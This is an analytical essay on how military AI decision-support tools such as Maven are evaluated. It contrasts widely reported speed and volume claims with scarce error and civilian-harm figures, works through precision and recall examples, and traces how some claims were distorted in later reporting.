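# Speed, error and civilian harm in the evaluation of military AI decision support

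## What do these systems do, and what can be measured about them?

A military decision support system is software that gathers or sorts information, or recommends actions, while a person makes the formal decision. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance and wargaming, but most of the controversy concerns their use in finding and processing targets. Recent versions use machine learning, for example to recognise vehicles in satellite pictures or to answer an officer's questions in ordinary language. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes them from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once activated. The difference can be small. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an automatic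 mode, in which it can fire without that decision.

Commanders and vendors mostly argue for these tools in terms of speed, volume and staff saved. Figures on mistaken identifications and on civilians killed or injured are much rarer. The reason may be innocent, since an armed force might measure its errors carefully but keep the results secret. Or attention to speed might be crowding out measures of error and harm, causing an organisation to collect, fund or act on them less than it otherwise would. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how a target gets from a sensor to a strike, and of what could be counted along the way.

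### From sensor to strike

The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the platform grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon founded in 2017. The wider programme produces computer-vision models that pick out objects in images, and the platform displays their detections on a map alongside many other kinds of data. Because the programme and the platform share a name, a claim about how well "Maven" performs may concern a model, the platform, or the soldiers using both.

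Suppose a lorry is parked under trees and might be a missile launcher. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals supply the data; US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model analyses the imagery, and if the lorry looks enough like a launcher, a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen. At this point the lorry is only a detection, and the analyst is responsible for reviewing the label.

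*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, sets out a fixed sequence of steps for a target that turns up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps are part of a longer six-phase cycle, which begins with the commander's objectives and which planners use for targets they know about in advance. The yellow box belongs to "find". At "fix", staff turn more sensors on the lorry to establish exactly where it is and to make a positive identification, which means judging what it is from its observed characteristics. Other sensors then track it, and if they lose it, staff normally have to fix it again.

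If the lorry still looks like a launcher, the targeting cell (the staff who find, check, rank and pass on targets) can nominate it. A nomination is a possible target that nobody has yet approved. It goes through several checks before an attack, some more binding than others. In vetting, intelligence agencies give their own view of what the object is and does. Vetting is optional, and the agencies' doubts do not bind the commander, who asks for it when the risk of a wrong characterisation is high. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies could not handle that many. In validation, staff test the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They also consult the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, and trained staff estimate the likely harm to civilians nearby. If the expected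 harm exceeds the limits for that theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

Maven also has functions at these later steps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. It describes a digital workflow that carries a strike request up the chain of command for approval. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user clicks on a detected object and compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Language models inside the platform can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

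A person therefore decides at least four things: whether the label is right, whether to nominate the target, which weapon to use, and whether to approve the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That seems accurate as a description of formal authority. But by the time a person makes the final decision, software has already influenced which lorries anyone looked at and in what order, and a launcher that the model missed may never reach a person.

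After the strike, the military reviews what it hit and with what effect. This review, called battle damage assessment, has three phases. Analysts first determine whether the weapon hit and how much physical damage is visible. They then assess whether the target can still function. Finally, they assess how much the loss of one launcher has weakened the wider target system, which here is the enemy's missile force. Maven can store these assessments.

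None of the three phases counts civilian casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list collateral damage assessment as a separate product of the same review. Battle damage assessment also uses the file that originally described the target. If the lorry was carrying vegetables, the physical phase can still record a direct hit and a destroyed vehicle. The error might or might not come to light in the functional phase, when the missiles keep coming.

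### Throughput, error and harm

Three kinds of measurement are possible along this path. Throughput measures record speed, volume or labour saved. Error measures record how often a tool or its users misidentify something. Harm measures record civilians killed or injured, or civilian objects damaged.

| Step | Throughput | Error | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and identification | Images processed per hour | Wrong labels; objects missed | None yet |
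| Checking and nomination | Nominations per day; staff needed | Wrong labels that staff pass on | A forecast only |
| Approval and strike | Minutes from detection to decision | Attacks on things that were not what staff believed | Deaths, injuries and damage occur |
| Review | Assessments finished per day | Identifications that later evidence overturns | Deaths, injuries and damage that investigators establish |

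Throughput is by far the easiest of these to measure. The software logs the time of every click, so ordinary use produces a rate of nominations per hour. Maven's best-known result, that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the output of one with more than 2,000, requires only a record of output and a headcount. Measuring error also requires ground truth, meaning a record of what was really there, established independently of the tool under test. The organisers of an exercise know where they parked the launchers, but in a war somebody has to go and find out, often in territory the enemy holds. Harm is even harder to measure because survivors usually know the most about it.

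A high throughput figure also doesn't show how carefully people checked each target. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such software his people spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. If software does the assembling, a cell can use the hours saved to examine each target more closely or to process more targets. A cell that processed more targets would score higher on nominations per hour than one that examined each target more closely. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but its support for this is that the interface lets people validate the labels. An error measure is needed to show how well they do so.

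### Precision and recall

Precision and recall are the two main measures of a detection tool's performance. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are what the tool says they are. Recall is the share of all objects of a given kind that the tool flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that a valley holds 1,000 lorries, of which 50 are launchers, and that the tool flags 60 of the lorries as launchers.

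| | Really a launcher | Not a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 | 20 (false positives) |
| **Not flagged** | 10 (misses) | 930 |

Precision is 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. One could also advertise 97 percent accuracy, since the tool classified 970 of the 1,000 lorries correctly. That figure sounds much better but means very little, because a tool that never flagged anything would score 95 percent.

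Precision also depends on where the tool is used. If the same tool is used in a valley with 5 launchers among 1,000 lorries, and it finds launchers and mistakes ordinary lorries for them at the same rates as before, it flags about 4 launchers and 21 ordinary lorries. Its precision drops to around 16 percent because launchers are scarcer there. Soldiers also told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. A single published precision figure is therefore of little use to a commander somewhere else unless it comes with the place, the season and the mix of objects.

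The kind of error that endangers civilians depends on what the tool is meant to detect. A launcher detector endangers them when it produces a false positive, such as marking a vegetable lorry as a launcher. If the tool is meant to detect civilians near a target, the dangerous error is a miss, because staff will then believe that an occupied building is empty.

### The model, the team and the ground

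All the measures in the last few paragraphs score the model's output. But a false positive from a decision support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the false information and acts on it, as Blanchard and Bruun point out. So an evaluation can also score the decisions of the people using the tool, and the results may be quite different.

If analysts reviewing the 60 flagged lorries in the earlier example discard 15 of the 20 wrong ones and, by mistake, 2 of the 40 right ones, they pass on 43 lorries, of which 38 are launchers. The team's precision is then 88 percent. If the analysts are hurried and catch only 5 of the 20 wrong ones, they pass on 53 lorries, still with 38 launchers among them, and precision falls to 72 percent. The model's score is the same in both cases, so a test of the model alone would not detect the effect of less careful checking. Automation bias, the tendency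 to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also weaken the analysts' scrutiny.

A fair evaluation compares staff using the tool with the same staff doing the same job without it. Probasco describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and opportunities for error, so even a tool with mediocre precision could improve on it.

The result on the ground is a third thing to score, and it does not always match the other two. A launcher may be correctly identified but stand beside a block of flats, and an attack that kills people in the flats would not appear in any error measure. Staff may also mistake an empty warehouse for an arms store. If the attack destroys this civilian building but injures nobody, the mistake would barely show in a casualty count. An evaluation therefore needs measures of both error and harm, and scoring only the model does not establish the effects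 of a strike.

### The duty to verify

Checking a target is a legal obligation. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military. Queguiner treats the article as the primary source for the precautions attackers must take. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but its Law of War Manual contains a similar duty. Caroline Krass, the Pentagon's general counsel, explained the manual's July 2023 revision in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The revised manual requires personnel to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective, and to take feasible precautions to verify that it is one. The revision also affirms that commanders may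 make timely decisions based on a good-faith reading of the information they have at the time.

How much checking the law requires depends largely on the word "feasible". When Algeria joined the protocol, it declared that the word covers what is feasible given the circumstances, information and means available at the time, according to the treaty records of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. This gives a hurried commander some leeway, though better tools may reduce it. One commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series from the US military academy at West Point, observes that the meaning of "feasible" has kept pace with new ways of gathering and combining data. If software can bring up a week of footage of the lorry in seconds, watching some of it becomes feasible, and skipping it becomes harder to excuse. On that reading, faster tools raise the standard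 of checking that the law expects. A court can apply the rule without a precision figure, but a commander who knew that two in five flags were wrong would have trouble arguing that a glance at the box was enough.

### What would count as evidence of crowding out

Crowding out is a causal claim, so a scarcity of error figures is not enough to establish it. The figures may have been just as scarce before anyone bought the software. Four kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and some are much stronger than others.

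Public reports from armed forces and companies are the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. Press officers in every field choose flattering numbers, and a military has a legitimate reason to hide its error rates, because an enemy would learn from them how to fool the tool. Probasco left out details of Maven because it was in operational use. Leaders' demands inside the organisation are stronger evidence. Probasco also found that General Michael Kurilla, an early champion of Maven, held its developers accountable for the efficiency of targeting rather than for platform milestones. This shows what the developers had to deliver, but it doesn't show that nobody was tracking mistakes.

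Funding and staffing are better evidence than press releases because they commit limited resources. An organisation that pays for more nominations and closes the office that studies civilian harm has chosen to fund one over the other. Its motive may still be unclear, because a new government may cut such an office for reasons unrelated to throughput. Testing is also often funded within larger budget lines, where outsiders cannot see whether it grew or shrank.

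Skipped checks are the closest to direct evidence that quotas crowd out scrutiny. If a cell takes on a quota and its analysts then spend less time on each nomination, send fewer to vetting and reject fewer, that is the pattern we would expect from crowding out. But doctrine allows commanders to forgo vetting, so an unvetted target has not necessarily been neglected. A low rejection rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that the cell has stopped checking properly, and only ground truth can distinguish the two. Such records are also mostly secret, and what becomes public tends to come from leaks, interviews and official investigations.

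Civilian harm matters most, but alone it is weak evidence of crowding out. Casualties depend on the weapons, the rules of engagement, population density, where the enemy hides and the number of strikes. If a force goes from 100 strikes that kill 20 civilians to 1,000 strikes that kill 100, deaths per strike halve and total deaths rise fivefold, but neither figure shows whether anyone checked less. The most persuasive case would combine the last two kinds of evidence from one unit over time. It would show that after the unit came under pressure to work faster, it shortened or dropped a particular check, and then began to carry out strikes based on the kind of misidentification that check used to catch.

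## Which speed and volume figures are reported?

Public statements show which results officials and companies choose to advertise, but they are weak evidence of crowding out. The best-known figures for Maven trace back to a few people, nearly all of whom helped build, run or sell it.

Several of the reported figures come from the 18th Airborne Corps and its Scarlet Dragon exercises. In the first exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and marines used commercial satellite imagery and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open on an Army base in North Carolina. The system sent the tank's position to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said in August 2024 that this "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes and that the corps could now do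 it in under one minute. A senior targeting officer in the corps estimated that one person could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That estimate appeared in a February 2024 Bloomberg feature, which OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military with Project Maven* (2024) discusses.

Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) covered a speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. Whitworth said that one targeting cell had cut its time from sensing to engagement "from hours to minutes" in an exercise, and that 20,000 people were actively using the agency's version of Maven.

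An anonymous NGA official gave two of the largest speed multipliers to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026. According to CSIS, the official said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models then made it five times faster again. GZERO Media (2026), reporting on an interview with Manson, described the second gain as a rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets processed a day.

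| Claim | Who made it | What it counts | Baseline | Setting | Error figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 staff match over 2,000 | Probasco, on the 18th Airborne Corps | "Performance", undefined | A US cell in Iraq, 2003 | Exercise | None |
| 80 targets an hour, against 30 | Senior targeting officer | Targets one person signs off | The same job without Maven | Personal estimate | None for the sign-offs |
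| Target pass in under a minute | Cogbill | Time to pass on one target | 743 minutes in 2020 | Exercise | None |
| Hours cut to minutes | Whitworth | Sensing to engagement | One cell's earlier time | Exercise | None |
| Tenfold gain from computer vision | Anonymous NGA official | "Targeting speed" | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Further fivefold gain from language models | Anonymous NGA official | Targets processed a day | Maven without them | Not stated | None |
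| Hours or days cut to seconds | Admiral Cooper | Unnamed "processes" | Not stated | War against Iran | None |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Army leaders, via Probasco | Targets chosen or dismissed | None | An aim | None |
| 20,000 users | Whitworth | Active users | Under 5,000 in March 2024 | Everyday use | None |
| Users double every six months | Palantir | Users | Palantir's own earlier counts | Everyday use | None |
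| 97 percent of time spent assembling data | Cukor | Analysts' time before Maven | None | Recollection | None |

The gains in the table vary widely. A target pass in under a minute is more than 700 times faster than the system's own first attempt, which took 743 minutes, but that comparison doesn't show how long soldiers would have needed with a radio and a map. Having 20 people do the work of 2,000 would be a hundredfold saving. The officer who estimated 80 sign-offs instead of 30 claimed a gain of only 2.7 times, but this estimate is the closest to a fair test because it compares one person doing the same job with and without the tool.

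Cukor's percentages allow a rough check on the larger multipliers. If analysts spent 97 percent of their time assembling data, and software did all of that work instantly, the same analysts could examine about 33 times as many targets with the same care. To examine a hundred times as many, they would also have to spend less time on each target or let the software do part of the analysis. Cukor was speaking loosely, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, gave a lower estimate. He said analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks, according to *Kill Chain*, Artificial Bureaucracy's essay on the history of American targeting. If software took over all of those tasks and nothing else, analysts could examine at most five times as many targets.

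Nobody has said what the tenfold figure is ten times larger than. CSIS also uses it for strikes, describing the more than 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day of the Iran war as ten times what was possible before Maven. That implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. But the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign in Iraq, lists about 19,900 aimpoints struck in 30 days, or some 660 a day. An aimpoint is a single spot that a weapon is meant to hit, and one target can contain several. Crews also found more than three quarters of these aimpoints on the battlefield or struck them in support of ground troops, which left only about 140 a day for the planned part of the campaign. So 100 targets a day may be a fair baseline for planned strikes, but it is far too low for air strikes in general. Manson was more careful about the Iran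 total, telling Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it "doesn't have to be because of AI".

User numbers are no easier to interpret. Whitworth was counting users of NGA Maven, an imagery tool that Breaking Defense distinguishes from Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS gives the Smart System more than 20,000 users in the same month and applies Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months to estimate roughly 80,000 for 2026. If the 20,000 is Whitworth's number, CSIS has applied one product's growth rate to another product's users. Growth is some evidence of quality. Analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first Maven algorithms, which flickered on and off and flagged everything in view, as Manson told Hendrix. But soldiers don't choose their software the way consumers do, so a high user count could mean that people trust the tool for good reason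 or that their headquarters told them to use it.

Figures from actual wars are vaguer. Cooper said of Iran that AI turns processes of hours or days into seconds, but didn't name any of those processes. For Ukraine, heltaher's *Project Maven*, a page on a personal website, credits the NGA with a time of under ten minutes to find, fix and finish a target. This figure deserves little weight because the same page misreports another of the agency's figures, as discussed below. Manson's account of Ukraine is less flattering and probably more reliable. In it, the war tested Maven and the system "still wasn't good enough", though its supporters could still argue afterwards that it was very helpful.

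Companies make the grandest and least testable claims. Palantir's chief executive said in December 2024 that Maven had "really changed the history of the world", which a reviewer for Lawfare called corporate hyperbole. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar was more concrete, telling CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery. This is a good argument for some kind of automation, since an image that nobody examines can't help anyone, including civilians, but it doesn't show how well any particular tool examines the images.

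### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted of these figures comes from a comparison of two targeting cells. Probasco wrote that the corps had shown "an ability to match the performance" of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, whereas the earlier one "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. Probasco doesn't specify whether performance means targets nominated, targets struck or minutes per target.

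Later accounts make stronger claims. Whitworth said the corps matched and "even" exceeded the 2003 cell. By 2026, CSET said 20 people were doing what "had required a team of 2,000". Newcastle University (2026) went further and wrote that the corps had used AI to shrink a team of 2,000 to 20, which wrongly implies that the corps had cut 1,980 people.

The 2003 targeting cell had far fewer than 2,000 people. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, written during the invasion by Orban, an Air Force sergeant, describes it as a "25-person team". The figure of 2,000 probably refers to the air operations centre in which the cell worked, where the Air Force counted 1,966 people on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. This is an inference from how close the numbers are, and *Kill Chain* gives a slightly different version, in which 2,000 people worked on targeting across the whole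 theatre. But the operations centre did far more than targeting. It ran an air campaign with about 1,800 aircraft, including refuelling, search and rescue, and the dropping of nearly 32 million leaflets. Only about 43 percent of its staff had formal training for such a centre, so the headcount is also a poor guide to how many people the work required.

Comparing only the cells gives 20 people against 25. Counting everyone who supported each cell would raise the 20 as well as the 25. Probasco found that at least 21 companies had helped develop the system, and watched their engineers sit beside the troops during an exercise, teaching them the software and collecting complaints about it.

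The two cells also had different tasks. The Air Force's list of time-sensitive targets in 2003 had three categories: Iraqi leaders, weapons of mass destruction and terrorists. Aircraft flew 156 missions against these targets and 686 against other mobile or important targets that came up at short notice. The total was 842 missions in 720 hours, or about 1.2 an hour. That would not be a demanding rate for Scarlet Dragon to match, although the total leaves out every candidate that the 2003 staff looked at and rejected. The listed targets were difficult because a computer-vision model can learn to recognise a tank, but establishing whether a particular general is inside a particular house depends on informants, intercepted calls and luck.

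The older cell also used computers. Orban described an officer calling up satellite photographs, maps, nearby aircraft and weapons stocks for a radar truck outside Baghdad "with a few clicks of a computer mouse", which could also describe a Maven demonstration. Another officer said the cell had got support to special forces teams within two or three minutes. Even earlier, in 2000, the head of the Air Force's combat command wanted to destroy newly found targets in "single-digit minutes", according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

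The 2003 staff spent some of their time protecting civilians. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes specialists who estimated the danger to people and buildings near each target, then looked for a weapon or an angle of attack that would reduce it. When they expected high collateral damage, their report went up the chain of command, sometimes as far as the Secretary of Defense. Troops in Scarlet Dragon rehearse some of this, since they have to filter possible targets down to lawful ones before they fire. But they fire live rounds at practice targets, such as inflatable tanks, with no civilians living nearby and no enemy trying to disguise the targets. An exercise also can't reproduce a month of round-the-clock war, when tired people must make the same judgement hundreds of times.

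The 2003 performance may also not have been worth matching, since a cell can be the fastest in American history and still have a dreadful record against the targets it most wants. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, and according to *Kill Chain* none of them killed its intended target. The bombs landed where planners had aimed them, but the leaders weren't there.

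In its summary of the 2003 Iraq campaign, the Air Force calculated that its leaflets would make 120,454 rolls of toilet paper. Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) pointed out that the summary did not assess the accuracy of any of the bombs. The military was therefore publishing volume figures without error figures 14 years before Project Maven began. This counts against the simplest version of the crowding-out story, because AI can't have started the practice, though it may have strengthened it.

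A more modest claim is probably justified. Without Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and other strikes have no easy access to satellite imagery and have to move each request along by hand. With Maven, 20 people at a corps headquarters could apparently do work that had previously needed the resources of a theatre-wide air headquarters. That would be a considerable achievement, but not a hundredfold gain in productivity.

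### How a hope became a strike rate

The figure of 1,000 an hour began as an aspiration. According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped that firing units would one day make "one thousand high-quality decisions" an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". Because dismissals count as decisions, a unit that rejected 950 of 1,000 objects would meet the goal just as well as one that approved them all.

The body of an August 2024 Army Times article refers to a goal of 1,000 "tactical decisions" an hour, but the headline describes small teams as able to "probe 1,000 targets per hour". The headline replaces decisions with targets, although "probe" could still include targets that someone examines and rejects.

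Polygon Journal's *US Army Explores an AI System Capable of Targeting 1,000 Objectives* covers the same exercises and the same remarks by Cogbill, but says the system could let small teams "strike up to 1,000 targets per hour". It leaves out decisions to dismiss a target and treats every decision as a strike. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, written after the start of the Iran war, says Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. This refers to nominations rather than strikes, but presents the figure as an existing capability instead of a goal.

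Breaking Defense quoted Admiral Whitworth as saying in a speech that Army leaders "are trying to leverage Maven to meet a new vision" of 1,000 decisions an hour, which again includes decisions both to choose and to dismiss targets. In a similar change, heltaher's page presents this goal as confirmation that the system was already generating 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The same page describes Cogbill's target pass, which may be only the handover of data from one unit to another, as a whole targeting cycle of under a minute.

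Not everyone garbled it. Vision of Humanity and *Kill Chain* both still present 1,000 an hour as a goal, so the error was avoidable.

Simple arithmetic would have shown that the strike version, 1,000 targets hit an hour, was wrong. The 2003 air campaign used 29,199 bombs and missiles in 720 hours, about 41 an hour. Hitting 1,000 targets an hour would take at least 1,000 weapons an hour, roughly 25 times that rate, and software can't supply the aircraft, crews or missiles. Even in Iran in 2026, US forces needed most of a day to hit their first 1,000 targets.

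Mistaking a goal of 1,000 decisions for a goal of 1,000 strikes changes what counts as success. If a cell finds a school on the target list, that counts towards the first goal but leaves it with one less strike to count towards the second. The Army's original wording was better than most of its critics and admirers realise, although it included no test for "high-quality", and it is easy to omit that word when reporting the goal.

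### Why buyers and sellers prefer these figures

Speed is valuable in war, and the special forces teams that got help within two or three minutes in 2003 would not have wanted to wait longer for more careful deliberation. But speed figures are also popular in large part because they are convenient.

Speed and volume figures are quick to collect. The 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors developed Maven in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, timed to match the corps's exercises. At the end of a cycle, the developers could compare their latest time with the previous one, and sometimes with a rival's, because the programme would give two or more companies the same task. A supplier can show within a quarter that its software saves ten minutes, but may need years and an independent investigation to prove that it led to fewer wrong strikes over a year of fighting.

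Speed and volume figures can also be compiled without ground truth, whether they count targets per hour or users and licences, which matter a great deal to a company's shareholders.

The definitions behind these figures are also loose enough to make a system look better. Someone has to decide when a target pass begins and ends, which staff belong to a cell, and whether a target counts as processed if an officer opens it and closes it again. If the people who choose these definitions also want the system to succeed, they can get an impressive ratio without lying, for example by starting the clock when the data arrives and leaving contractors out of the headcount.

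Finally, speed figures reveal little that an enemy could use, so an admiral can announce at a conference that a task now takes minutes. The need to keep error rates secret is real, but the secrecy is also convenient because it lets the favourable speed figures circulate without them.

Accuracy figures probably exist for Scarlet Dragon, at least. An exercise has a known ground truth, and the programme hired a company, MORSE Corporation, to test and evaluate the software continuously. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, so people on the exercise almost certainly cared about more than speed. Probasco reports this as "justified skepticism", but doesn't say how far the accuracy had fallen.

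## How often are the tools wrong?

Only a handful of accuracy figures for American targeting tools are public, and most of those are several years old and second-hand. The Scarlet Dragon testers may have others that they haven't published.

### The published figures

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, as summarised by the Kyiv Independent. Soldiers correctly identified a tank in various kinds of imagery 84 percent of the time. Maven's rate was closer to 60 percent, and fell to 30 percent in snow.

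These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many images the test included, how long the soldiers had and what counted as a correct answer. The 60 percent could mean that Maven missed two in five tanks (if it is recall) or that two in five of the things it labelled as tanks were something else (if it is precision). Military Times was still using the same figures after the Iran war began, but it applied the 60 percent to objects in general and the snow figure to any bad weather or poor visibility. If the test covered only tanks, it is a poor guide to how well Maven recognises a bus or a person.

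Maven may still be a better choice than soldiers despite its lower score. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks, and soldiers have time to examine only a tenth of the imagery. If they find 84 percent of the tanks in that tenth, they find about 8. Software that examines all the imagery and finds 60 percent of the tanks finds 60, but it also produces many more false alarms. This is a good reason to use a tool that scores worse than a person, as long as somebody has time to check its output.

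Maven's accuracy has also varied widely from place to place. In its first trial, in December 2017, software analysed video from a small drone over a battlefield in the Middle East. According to a Defense One report reposted by UAS Vision, it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after just over a week and a handful of updates. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. The Economist's review of the same book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

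According to the same review, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed in Ukraine, long after its deployment there. At that rate, a square of countryside 10 kilometres on each side would produce 1,000 false detections. An officer working through 80 an hour would need more than 12 hours just to reject them, unless a filter removed most of them first.

The Air Force's best-known figure comes from a 2021 test of an experimental program. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90 percent in the headline was the algorithm's confidence in its answers, not its measured accuracy. The program had done well with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Its performance fell sharply when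 it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Military Times describes the 25 percent figure as accuracy in "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a change of sensor in a test.

A search found no newer accuracy rate for Maven's target recognition from 2025 or 2026. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran. The older figures therefore show only past performance, and the current models may well be much better.

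The NGA, which runs Maven's computer vision, has offered a speed figure instead. Whitworth acknowledged in a 2025 speech, which the agency published as *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, that everyone wants "a report card", and said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. But he said the best way to measure the year was by how quickly the agency ran inference, the step in which a trained model processes new images. He reported that delays in this step had fallen by 80 percent. He gave The Cipher Brief much the same answer in an interview.

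Inference speed doesn't show whether a model distinguished a soldier from a farmer. In the same speech, Whitworth said that a tool for processing maritime safety messages had reduced data-entry errors by 35 percent. So the agency can publish error figures when an enemy has little use for them.

The agency probably has accuracy figures for its targeting models too. By the time of the speech, it had accredited two models, including one that Maven uses, against standards meant to ensure reliable identification. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, the agency has since invited companies to submit their models to a 90-day validation process. The speech is a clear example of an official answering a question about error with a measure of speed, but it doesn't show that the agency neglected error internally.

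### Speed and error in the same experiment

The Air Force's DASH experiments in 2025 tested a different kind of tool, software that drafts plans (called "courses of action") for jobs such as an air strike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. The Air Force has published the speed and error results together.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reported that in the second experiment an algorithm produced a plan in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Some proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the gain in speed at about 400 times. The reported times give a gain of only 96 times, so the larger figure probably also counts the extra plans that the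 software produced. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* called the software's recommendations "comparably accurate". That could be consistent with Claude's account if the human plans also had flaws.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that in the third experiment, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human planners' plans. The human planners took about 19 minutes. This is evidence that a faster tool can also make fewer errors, and the Air Force deserves some credit for measuring both speed and error.

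The conditions of the comparison favoured the software, though. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read it. The comparison set the best tool's 97 percent against 48 percent for human planners generally. The simulation only partly included weather, which had caused problems for the earlier software, and the organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. The experiment also didn't test target identification, so a viable plan could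 still send a bomb to the wrong building.

### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a tool searches 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. Its recall is 90 percent, so it flags 90 of the launchers. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 198. Only about 31 percent of the 288 flagged vehicles are launchers.

More generally, let *p* be the share of vehicles that are launchers, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

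precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With recall and the false-alarm rate held constant, precision falls as launchers become scarcer, as in the earlier example of the two valleys.

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83 percent |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31 percent |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4 percent |

As an air campaign destroys its targets, the lower rows of this table apply. If an air force destroys 90 of the 100 launchers in the first week, the share of the tool's flags that are correct falls from about one in three to about one in 23, even though the software has not changed. Analysts who based their trust in the tool on its accuracy in the first week would trust it far too much in the second.

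Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than finding the last few launchers does. In the original example, raising recall to 100 percent would increase precision only to 34 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would increase it to 82 percent.

A second check can have a similar effect. If another sensor with the same error rates examined the 288 flagged vehicles, it would flag 81 launchers and about 4 other vehicles. Precision would rise to 95 percent, but 9 more launchers would be missed. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he looks for several overlapping sources before he considers an identification positive, and this arithmetic supports that practice. But the calculation holds only if the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. Two cameras might both mistake a lorry carrying a long pipe for a launcher. An analyst who glances at a picture that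 software has already labelled is not an independent check either.

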